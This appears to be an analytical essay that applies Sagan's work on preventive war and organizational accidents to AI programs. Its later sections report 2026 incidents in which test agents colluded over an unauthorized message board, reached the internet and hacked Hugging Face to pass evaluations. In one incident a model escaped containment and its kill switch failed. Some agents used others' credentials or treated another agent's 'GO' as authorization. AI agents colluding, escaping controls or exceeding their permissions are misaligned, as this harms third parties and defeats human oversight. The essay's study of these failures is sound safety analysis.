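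## Military organizations and preventive attack on AI programs

A state could try to stop a rival's AI program while it still can, using attacks too small to provoke nuclear retaliation. Whether a government tries this depends partly on who advises it. Sagan thought military officers were more likely than civilians to recommend preventive war, so he expected the danger of such wars to grow as nuclear weapons spread to states where officers have a large say. Most of his evidence comes from the early Cold War. The advice that Israeli and American leaders reportedly received before their attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fits his argument less well.

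### Why officers might favour preventive war

Sagan gives five reasons:

1. People who choose a military career, and whom the military then trains, tend to think that war is coming sooner or later. Someone who believes this would rather fight while still ahead.
2. Officers think in narrowly military terms. Victory means beating the enemy's forces, and the diplomatic, moral and domestic costs of starting a war weigh less with them.
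3. They prefer offence and decisive operations, because an attacker can follow its own plan and make the enemy react.
4. They plan one step at a time, so they concentrate on the war and neglect what comes after it.
5. They see the postwar world as the politicians' job.

The claim covers only preventive war. Sagan accepts that officers may be no keener than civilians on using force in general.

His main evidence comes from the United States. In September 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote in a secret report that the country could not allow an aggressor to strike first. In April 1950 a National Security Council paper known as NSC-68 objected that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans and the allies would find it repugnant. President Truman also rejected preventive war, and in a broadcast that year he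 called it a weapon of dictators. When Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued for preventive nuclear war in the press a few months after NSC-68, Truman fired him.

The idea of preventive war came back under President Eisenhower. In 1953 and 1954 the Air War College produced a study called Project Control, which proposed that the United States take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe, dissolved the Cominform (its organization of communist parties) and gave up its alliance with China. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was enthusiastic about the study, but State Department officials complained that it was preventive war under another name.

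General Nathan Twining of the air force went furthest. His August 1953 memorandum, "The Coming National Crisis", warned that the Soviet Union would soon have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on the whims of "a small group of proven barbarians". He wanted the military to be ready before then to support decisions that might mean general war. The Joint Chiefs were calmer, but Radford still told the National Security Council in November 1954 that they could guarantee success only in a war fought before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

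Eisenhower opposed preventive war on practical rather than moral grounds. He doubted that war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and could not see what the United States would do with a victory. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers to imagine the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok with no government or communications, and its people starving.

Sagan finds the same split over China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The State Department expected China to stay weak and cautious even with a bomb, and thought an unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation. The Joint Chiefs thought a conventional strike was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well. But civilian officials under Kennedy and Johnson also asked Moscow to join an attack or at least tolerate one, and dropped the idea largely because Moscow refused and might have retaliated. In 1969 the Soviet military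 prepared to attack China's nuclear sites, and its pilots practised on targets built to resemble them. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, did not approve the plan. Sagan thinks an American nuclear alert was part of the reason.

These episodes are strong evidence that senior officers wanted options their civilian leaders refused, but weaker evidence about officers in general. Sagan names six generals who privately sympathized with preventive nuclear war, and all six belonged to the air force, as did the college behind Project Control. The enthusiasm may have come more from the service that expected to do the bombing than from military life in general. Some civilians shared it, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann.

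### Evidence that soldiers can be the cautious ones

Waltz did not believe soldiers were more likely than civilians to recommend force in a crisis, and thought they might be more cautious. The best-known research on the question, *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) by the political scientist Richard Betts, supports him. Betts examined American decisions about military intervention after 1945 and found that officers were on the whole no more eager than civilians to intervene, although once fighting began they tended to want to use more force and to use it sooner.

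Betts and Sagan can both be right, because officers can be cautious about intervention and still favour preventive war. After China entered the Korean War in November 1950, Truman's senior military and civilian advisers alike recommended against using the atomic bomb in Korea, while several generals privately favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union. Soldiers die in distant interventions for a limited gain, whereas a preventive war could, at least on paper, remove the main enemy for good.

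Elected leaders have ordered the actual preventive attacks on nuclear programs, which is a harder problem for Sagan. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister in 1981, defended the bombing of the Iraqi reactor as "anticipatory self-defense". According to Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran*, he said the attack would be a precedent for every future Israeli government, and in 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria.

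Israel's defence establishment at first restrained Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu from attacking Iran's nuclear project. Netanyahu wanted to attack between 2010 and 2012, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran’s Nuclear Project?* (2025), but the defence establishment doubted that Israel had the necessary capabilities and feared retaliation by Iran and its allies. The United States also objected.

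### The attacks on Iran

By 2025 those military obstacles had shrunk. Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Iran, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that Israeli leaders had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, with or without American help, because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences later in the year. Israel attacked on 13 June, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Netanyahu acknowledged that Iran had been months or a year away from a weapon, and American intelligence had not concluded that Iran's leader had decided to build one. The attack was therefore preventive, although officials often described the threat as imminent.

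Most of Israel's security establishment supported the attack this time, but the Jerusalem Post describes the decision as largely Netanyahu's. According to Israel National News, Eyal Zamir, the military chief of staff, presented the final plan, and the cabinet approved it by a show of hands.

One American general behaved much as Sagan would predict. Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, led a faction that wanted a joint strike with Israel, according to a New York Times report cited in Ynet's *The US general Israel doesn’t want to strike Iran without*. But officers disagreed. The Independent reported that when Kurilla asked for more weapons for the region, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's civilian policy chief, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, resisted. *Pentagon split over Trump’s Israel policy* (Smith, 2025) describes requests for resources to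 defend Israel, which an officer could make without wanting to attack anyone.

Waltz was right that a preventive strike which leaves the rival's potential intact has to be repeated. Within eight months Iran had replaced about half of the missiles and launchers it had lost. Waltz also expected the prospect of repeated strikes to deter governments, but the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and several Arab states and choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, where the crisis was still going on in December.

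The fullest account of the American decision is a New York Times investigation, published in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). Netanyahu told President Trump in February that the risks of acting would only grow as Iran built more missiles and shielded its nuclear program. Pete Hegseth, a former National Guard officer in the civilian post of defence secretary, was the cabinet's keenest advocate of war. Vice-President JD Vance opposed it. Caine warned that a long campaign would drain American weapons stocks and that Iran might block the strait. He constantly asked, "And then what?", the question that officers in Sagan's account neglect. But he never told Trump not to attack, because he saw his job as presenting options and risks.

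Caine's real opinion is hard to establish. *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (Axios, 2026) cites one source who called him a "reluctant warrior" and another who denied that he was sceptical. Trump dismissed the reports of warnings and said Washington would win easily (Kemp and Dunlop, *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks*, 2026). Axios published its story five days before the war began, so hindsight cannot explain it, although officers had an obvious motive to tell reporters about their doubts after the war went badly. Boot, in *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military’s Warning on Iran Seriously*, interpreted the leaks at the time as a campaign by the military to air its worries.

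The Jerusalem Post describes a less cautious Caine, reporting that he was critical in persuading Trump that the war was viable, and that neither he nor Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor, warned strongly enough about the strait. The same article contains the best evidence for Sagan, because it shows a general using "better now than later" reasoning. Zamir admitted to the Americans that Israel could wait some months, but argued that waiting would make the war much harder. Iran had 2,500 missiles and was making 200 to 300 a month, so it would have between 3,700 and 4,300 in six months and between 4,900 and 6,100 in a year. Netanyahu made the same argument to Trump, so the general and the politician seem to have reasoned alike.

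As the war went on, the American commanders became more openly cautious. In July Cooper recommended halting the bombing around the strait because it had reached the limit of its effectiveness, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) reports that Caine and the vice-president both had concerns about escalation. By August Caine was privately warning that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's goals, according to Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026).

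| Decision | Officers | Civilian leaders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Many, mostly in the air force, favoured preventive war | Truman and Eisenhower refused | No attack |
| United States on China, early 1960s | Joint Chiefs thought a strike feasible | Interested, but only if Moscow agreed | No attack |
| Soviet Union on China, 1969 | Prepared a strike | Politburo did not approve it | No attack |
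| Israel on Iran, 2010–12 | Had strong reservations | Netanyahu in favour | No attack |
| Israel on Iran, 2025 | Mostly in favour | Netanyahu in favour | Attack |
| United States on Iran, 2026 | Caine warned of risks but did not object | Trump in favour, Vance against | Attack |

In these cases, the attacks came when the civilian leader wanted one and the military did not block it. Officers never pushed an unwilling leader into attacking. Sagan's remedy, firm civilian control, worked under Truman and Eisenhower because both opposed preventive war. It offers no protection when the civilian leader favors an attack. Pessimists can still cite the Iranian cases as evidence that preventive attacks occur, but they cannot put most of the blame on generals.

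Officers' advice in these cases seems to depend on how likely they think an attack is to succeed. Radford expected to win in 1954, and Israel's commanders came to support an attack once Iran's air defences were gone. Israeli professionals in 2010 and Caine in 2026 warned that a campaign would be hard. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern, and such patterns are easy to find after the fact. But it would explain why a narrowly military outlook sometimes produces hawks and sometimes doves. It also gives a reason to worry about AI, because some ways of attacking an AI program look easy.

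### Who would recommend attacking an AI program

Attacks under MAIM could range from hacking and sabotage to missile strikes. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds assassination and threats against people such as researchers and investors. Nearly all of these methods have precedents in efforts to stop nuclear programs. In June 2025, for instance, Israel killed at least ten Iranian nuclear scientists.

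The armed forces would plan the missile strikes, but military cyber commands and intelligence agencies would carry out most of the other attacks. AI companies would probably advise on targets, and Mueller also mentions that they might attack their commercial rivals. Sagan's reasons apply more strongly to some of these organizations than to others.

Armies and air forces have the training and the preference for offence that he describes. But bombing data centres inside a nuclear-armed country might provoke nuclear retaliation against the attacker's own bases and cities. Even planners who ignored diplomacy and morality would therefore have a reason for caution that American planners lacked when they considered bombing China, which did not yet have nuclear weapons.

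The preference for offence is probably strongest in a cyber command. Its access to a rival's network lasts only until the rival notices the intruder or repairs the flaw, so its officers have a reason to act early even if nobody thinks war is inevitable. Israel faced a similar pressure in Iran, where its agents had smuggled in drones and missile launchers. Shih and colleagues report that the risk of discovery partly influenced when Israel attacked, but not its earlier decision to attack. A government that had hidden malicious code in a laboratory's computers would face the same pressure. A cyber command may also judge itself by things that are easy to count, such as machines disabled or days of training lost, which are poor measures of whether the rival has become less dangerous. Like the American air force in 1953, it would expect to be the service that carries out the attack.

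Intelligence agencies have mixed incentives. They already run sabotage and assassination campaigns, but an agency that is stealing a laboratory's models has a reason not to wreck the laboratory, because it would lose its source. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies do the pioneering and then put the results to better use, in which case they would want more spying and no sabotage. An agency's analysts may also be less alarmed than the politicians they serve. Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, said the real division over Iran's intentions was between the spies and the politicians.

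AI companies may select for a belief similar to that of military officers. People who expect AI to decide which country dominates the world have a strong reason to work at a frontier laboratory, and governments rely on such people to tell them how far along a rival is. A company would also gain commercially if an attack crippled a foreign competitor. But its own staff and data centres would be the obvious targets for retaliation, so it has more reason than a general to consider the consequences of an attack. It is unclear which of these influences is stronger.

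No one in these organizations is responsible for the whole decision. Before the 2026 war, a senior official told Axios that everyone has a job to do, and that "Caine isn't worrying about diplomatic fallout". This is almost exactly what Sagan predicts about narrow roles, and the same could be true of an engineer who estimates a rival model's abilities or a hacker who reports that an attack is ready.

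Theft complicates civilian control. Ministers, regulators and company boards at least know that a frontier AI program exists when their own state builds it, but if the state steals a model, the service that stole it may be the only institution that knows, and may also be the one that would use the model in an attack. Sagan's worry about weak civilian control hardly applies to the two leading AI powers, but it could apply to some later holders. He gives the example of Pakistan, whose generals urged an attack on India in 1962 while the Indian army was fighting China. Three years later, Pakistan's military-controlled government did attack, hoping to take Kashmir before India completed a build-up.

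### Whether secrecy weakens civilian restraint

American civilian leaders rejected preventive war in the 1950s mostly because of the consequences of fighting one openly. NSC-68 said that the public and the allies would be appalled, and Eisenhower dreaded having to govern a ruined Soviet Union. Secretly corrupting a training run would require no occupation, and the public and allies would not be appalled if they never learned of it. A covert attack therefore removes many of the reasons civilians were more cautious than their generals. Civilians would still have to judge whether the attack would work and whether the victim would find out who did it, but their main source of advice on both would usually be the agency proposing the attack.

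Mueller also points out that defences discourage an attacker only if attacking has some downside, because otherwise even a tiny chance of success is worth taking. Suppose stopping a rival's project is worth 1,000 to a government, and each available attack has a 2 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected gain from each attack is 20. A missile strike is a bad idea if the losses from weapons used, retaliation and damaged friendships total 300, but a hacking operation with losses of 5 looks worthwhile, and the government might repeat it every month.

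Secrecy also reduces the number of advisers consulted. According to the Irish Times account, the White House kept the planning group small even for the open war of 2026, leaving out the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage the largest oil supply disruption in history, and the director of national intelligence. A covert operation against a foreign AI laboratory would presumably involve even fewer people.

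Covert action might, however, take the place of an open attack, which would be worse. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Israel repeatedly put off a full-scale attack on Iran while continuing sabotage and assassinations, which former prime minister Naftali Bennett called "a thousand pinpricks". Leaders who can act covertly are under less pressure to attack openly. Mueller also expects attacks small enough to conceal to have smaller effects. The Iranian example supports this defence of covert action only up to a point, since years of it were still followed by two open attacks.

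### "Better now than later" without the generals

A civilian who believes that the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the rest can reach Twining's conclusion without any military training. Suppose an attack would do a government 100 units of harm, and domination by its rival would do it 10,000. If the attack cuts the chance of domination from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, it prevents 200 units of harm on average and seems worthwhile. If domination would do only 1,000 units of harm, the same attack prevents 20 on average and makes no sense. The result changes because of the assumed harm of domination, regardless of whether a general or a software executive supplies the figures.

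Eisenhower faced the same kind of argument, but he was not sure that the war was coming or that winning it would leave his country better off. Attacking AI programs raises similar questions, including how long an attack would help. Iran restored half of its lost missiles in eight months, and destroying the world's five largest AI sites might delay the largest training runs by little more than half a year. If the government in the example had to attack three times to keep the danger down, it would lose 300 to avoid losing 200.

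Another question is which side time favours. In February 2026 Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, advised him that his position would get stronger every day, while Netanyahu told him that delay would make everything harder. The envoys were thinking about negotiations and Netanyahu about missiles, so a president could find support for whichever view he preferred. AI offers even more measures to choose from. A government may think a rival is catching up if it looks at test scores, but falling behind if it looks at chips.

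An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less about the program it targeted. Danny Citrinowicz, who once headed the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence, complained in June 2025 that after the strikes Israel no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium or centrifuges were. A country whose AI laboratories had been sabotaged would have good reason to move its work somewhere less visible, and the next warning about its progress would rest on weaker evidence. That might make another attack more likely, because leaders tend to fear the worst about a program they cannot see. An Israeli official justified the 2025 strikes this way, asking what would happen if Iran rushed to build a bomb and nobody noticed.

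### What evidence would show a military bias

An attack plan is weak evidence that officers favour attacking, since planning is part of their job. Trump, for example, pressed Caine for weeks to prepare a wide range of plans against Iran, according to KRDO. To find Sagan's bias in a state's AI policy, a researcher would need to know what officers and civilians each recommended about the same proposed attack, preferably before the leader had made a preference known. The researcher would also have to allow for differences in expertise, since officers might favour a hacking operation only because they know better than civilians that it will probably work.

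Researchers could separate the two with an experiment that gives the same scenario to officers, intelligence analysts, civilian officials and employees of AI companies, and randomly varies the chance of success, the risk of retaliation and whether the attack would stay secret. Sagan would expect officers to choose an attack more often even when the stated odds are identical. If secrecy made civilians much more willing to attack but hardly affected officers, that would suggest that covert options weaken the restraint he relied on.

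For AI, the evidence so far is mostly analogy. Mueller's analysis deals mainly with what national leaders believe. Governments keep records of military advice secret for a long time, and Sagan was writing some forty years after Twining's memorandum. The accounts of the Iranian decisions appeared much sooner, but they depend heavily on anonymous officials who contradict one another. Rules about who can authorize an attack might become public earlier than the advice, including whether a cyber command may disrupt a foreign AI laboratory on its own initiative or must first ask the head of government.

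## Organizational accidents in AI programs

A government that never attacks a rival's AI program could still accidentally cause serious harm with its own. Sagan's argument about accidents applies to AI laboratories as well as armed forces, and some evidence now exists to test it. In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had got into other organizations' computers during tests.

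### Two views of accidents

Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. Their instruments also indicated that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps cooling the reactor. The faults were ordinary, and the operators' decisions made sense given what they could see.

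Perrow concluded that some systems will have accidents like this sooner or later, however careful their staff are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that people struggle to understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, leaving little time to notice a mistake and stop. A nuclear power station has both features. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff can take a few days to fix a mix-up over exam rooms. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers know most of what can go wrong.

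Sagan accepts this and adds the role of internal politics. The head of an organization may put safety first while people further down care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. These conflicts help explain why organizations build accident-prone systems and why they often learn little when something goes wrong.

A more hopeful school of researchers, which grew out of studies of American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, holds that well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology for years with hardly any serious accidents. They install backups, learn from small mistakes, and train and discipline their staff until safety becomes a habit. Waltz reaches a similar conclusion from the nuclear record. Every nuclear state had crude weapons at first and kept control of them, even though relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China were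 at their worst in those years.

Sagan finds a weakness in each of these methods. Backups make a system harder to understand and may share a hidden flaw. If two independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred times they are needed, both would fail together once in 10,000 times, or 0.01 per cent. But if there is also a one in 200 chance that a single cause disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.51 per cent, roughly fifty times higher. A third safeguard with the same flaw would barely change that figure. Organizations add such backups anyway, sometimes because they must be seen to act after an accident and sometimes because the backup brings a unit more money and staff.

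Blame makes it harder for organizations to learn from accidents. Leaders prefer to find an operator at fault, because firing someone is easier than changing a procedure and clears the leaders of responsibility. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about mistakes when they can. A strong safety culture can also backfire if people become so proud of their organization that they dismiss critics and cover up failures.

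### Near-accidents with American nuclear weapons

On 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, but no one discovered this until the expected explosion did not occur. Testing the equipment and watching for missiles were both sensible, but a test during the crisis looked just like an attack.

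Sagan found other incidents from the same weeks. Strategic Air Command (SAC) secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody responsible considered what Soviet intelligence might conclude if it knew about the warheads and then saw the launch. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles to be able to launch them on their own. When investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep it from higher authorities.

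According to Sagan, the commands changed none of the relevant procedures after these incidents, and they repeated the same accident-prone operations during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973.

His most striking example is a safety measure that created a new danger. The United States built radars at Thule, in Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the radar links went dead, SAC would not know whether communications had failed or an attack had begun. The air defence command therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted certainty and a source of warning under its own control, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling overhead to check whether the base had been destroyed. The bomber was on airborne alert and carried thermonuclear weapons. Nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters imagined that it might crash and that its bombs might explode, which would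 have looked exactly like a Soviet attack on the base.

In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed near Thule. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Civilian officials cancelled the airborne alert, but SAC kept planning to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

A believer in high reliability can point out that the bombs' safety features worked, and that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. Sagan compares the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, which two states managed once. The incidents don't settle which view of the risk of nuclear war is right, because in every near-accident something also stopped the accident. They are better evidence about how well organizations learn, since SAC had clear warnings and mostly carried on as before. The Tampa alarm ended because the officers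 had time to wait and see whether the missile arrived.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were meant to work separately and offline found ways to communicate and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find a way to pass the test. OpenAI let in outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings, which Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarized in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack.

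On 20 September another research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used other people's access keys to get Census Bureau data, and that one had bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents that occurred during their own evaluations.

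The July break-in fits half of Perrow's theory well. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another, but the agents turned a shared internal service they relied on into a message board. The company had trained some agents to cooperate on other tasks, and it believes the habit spread to agents that had no permission to cooperate. The test also played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The service, the training and the hard test each had a sensible purpose, but nobody had planned for the combination.

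But the system was not tightly coupled. People had weeks to act, so the failure was in what they understood and told one another. An agent left the first message on 12 May, nearly two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed the messages and some unauthorized internet access in late May. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had knocked out the shared service, security staff withdrew exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board, though the leaders handling the incident did not understand what the board was. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI's security monitoring did not prompt the investigation that uncovered all this until 19 July.

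This case is closer to Sagan's account than to Perrow's, though it looks more like bounded rationality than organizational politics. Sagan quotes James March and Herbert Simon, who argued that members of an organization see the world through the concepts in its vocabulary. OpenAI's security staff had categories for an outage and for exposed credentials, and they dealt with both, but agents that organized themselves across separate tests were something new.

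Believers in high reliability also have a good case. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it was not running them on these tests. It says the system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, since OpenAI had by then refined its monitoring with the incident in mind, and a known accident is easier to catch than an unknown one. Even so, a laboratory that had switched on its existing tools and passed on the warnings from May might well have prevented the break-in.

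OpenAI's tests closely parallel the case of the Thule bomber. The company ran them to find out which safeguards its models needed, and it reduced the safeguards during the tests to measure the models fully. The effort to make the models safe to release therefore put them in the position where they did the most damage. The incidents during evaluations at Anthropic and Meta suggest that this hazard is general, because measuring a dangerous ability requires giving a model some chance to use it.

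OpenAI responded better than SAC had. It published its failures, paused some training for two weeks in August, and wrote clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. In May the first warnings had reached nobody who could act on them. When the model got out in September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a very severe alert was false. If the September alert was that severe, the run continued for five times as long as the rule allowed.

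OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that include training without a live internet connection and a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also monitors all internal uses in which models have tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is the trial-and-error learning that high reliability requires. But the 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, so the system does little good if staff spend an hour deciding whether to use it.

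It is harder to say how much internal politics contributed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that outside testing before a release took days or weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to competition. His account is evidence of pressure across the industry, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI ignored a warning to protect a deadline. METR's investigators spent only six days on the premises, which was too short to reconstruct office politics. Four outside groups have since begun longer assessments inside the company and may learn more, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

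Culture is equally hard to judge from outside. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's position in August was that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. By late September, TechSpot had reported that Anthropic admitted its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. Anthropic's confidence could come from a culture that makes accidents rarer or from the pride that Sagan warns about. Outsiders would need comparable incident counts from both companies to tell.

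None of this proves Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, since OpenAI did not take many ordinary precautions. He may still be right in the long run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets a goal of structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

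The disclosed damage was also small. The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no evidence that they had seen Australian patients' records. The incidents show that leading laboratories can lose control of their agents repeatedly within a few months. It is still unclear whether such an accident could do harm on the scale of a nuclear accident.

### Whether a new holder would have more accidents

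Sagan gives five reasons to expect more accidents in new nuclear states than in old ones: poor safety resources, secrecy, short warning times, delegated authority and domestic unrest. Some of these reasons apply much more strongly than others to a state that steals a frontier model.

Poor states build cruder weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's bomb design packed in so much uranium that one of them thought a rifle bullet could set it off. For AI, the scarce resource is more likely to be compute than money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A thief that could run 10,000 copies of a model without monitoring could run only about 8,300 with it. The developer loses the same share, but a state that stole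 a model because it was behind has more reason to resent the loss. This hardly applies to a large, rich thief.

Secrecy is the nuclear problem that carries over most strongly to AI programs. Most newer nuclear states hid their weapons programs from outsiders and from most of their own institutions. Sagan argues that few people check such programs for safety, and that no public debate challenges the officers and scientists who run them. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work on nuclear history Hatz reviews, similarly find that secrecy can badly damage an organization's ability to think through its decisions. A state running a stolen model has the usual reasons for secrecy and also a theft to hide, perhaps even from its own safety regulators.

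Secrecy also makes it much easier to mistake an accident for an attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and said so publicly the next day. An intelligence service running the agents on a stolen model would probably have said nothing, and the victim would have had no reason to think the break-in was an accident. A government whose health or census records were involved would presumably have treated it as espionage. This could lead to Sagan's worst case, in which the other side responds to an accident as if it were an attack.

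Opaque nuclear programs cannot carry out full-scale tests without being noticed, which makes it difficult to develop safe designs. South African engineers, for example, judged that their country's first, untested device fell short of the safety and reliability standards they were drawing up. This problem does not apply to a stolen AI model, which a thief can test as often as their compute allows without producing a seismic signal.

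The argument about short warning times needs more adjustment to apply to AI. The superpowers had hours to decide whether a warning was real in the 1950s, about half an hour in the 1960s, and less than ten minutes only after missile submarines began patrolling near their coasts. New nuclear rivals such as India and Pakistan share a border, so they start with the shortest times. Distance makes little difference to AI. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people understand what is happening, much as trading programs drove down share prices within minutes in 2010. That danger comes from the systems' speed, regardless of who built them. But a stolen model becomes less useful for hacking over time, which gives a thief a reason to use it before anyone has tested it properly.

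Delegation creates a risk that a subordinate will act on a false alarm. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave senior commanders authority to use 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads against Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. On 28 January 1991, American bombs hit an ammunition store near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington about it. An Iraqi commander who had lost contact with Baghdad might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

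A state that uses AI delegates to the model as well as to officers. In July one of OpenAI's agents recognized that it should not run code on a real company's systems and paused, until another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code. A state that expected to lose contact with its hackers or its main data centres might give agents standing orders, as Saddam did with his commanders. Developers also delegate a lot to agents, so delegation makes every holder of frontier AI more prone to accidents, and insecure holders most of all.

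Of the accident risks Sagan describes, those from domestic unrest apply least to AI. Waltz asked whom the factions in a civil war would aim their nuclear weapons at, and Sagan answered that the danger was accidental, such as a gun battle at a storage site. Model weights pose no such danger because they cannot explode. Two of Sagan's other examples are more relevant. In 1992 a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania reported a virus in the safety computers, and investigators concluded that he had planted it himself to earn a bonus. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across China because he thought the weapons program needed a public success to protect it from radicals. An intelligence service that has taken great risks to steal a model may also want a quick success to show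 its leaders.

### What a thief leaves behind

A developer surrounds its model with software and instructions that are not part of the weights. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack the infrastructure around it during the same kind of exercise. It found that attacks could become more than a hundred times less frequent when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. Suppose an agent goes out of bounds in one task in 100 without this protection and in one in 10,000 with it. A thief running 10,000 tasks a day with the bare weights would have 100 such episodes a day, while a developer running the same number with the protection would have one. The measured difference comes from a single kind of hacking exercise and may be much smaller for office work, but many thieves would want the model for hacking.

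A thief may be able to steal this software too, or write its own, but would find it harder to replace the developer's knowledge of how the model came to behave as it does. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the July activity, and found that cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common as training went on. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what investigators would need. A thief with only the weights could do very little of this investigation.

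| What investigators need | Developer | Thief with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| To run the model and reproduce the behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Complete records of what the agents did | Yes, for its own runs | Only for its own runs |
| Interviews with staff who trained the model | Yes | No |
| A search of the training data for similar incidents | Yes | No |
| Experiments that leave out part of the training data | Yes, at a cost | No |

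The staff matter because some of what they know is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. An engineer may remember, for example, that a certain kind of task made an earlier version behave oddly. Even the developer failed to use such knowledge in May, when one team had seen the warning signs and the people in charge had not. Someone who has never met that team would be even less able to use what it knows.

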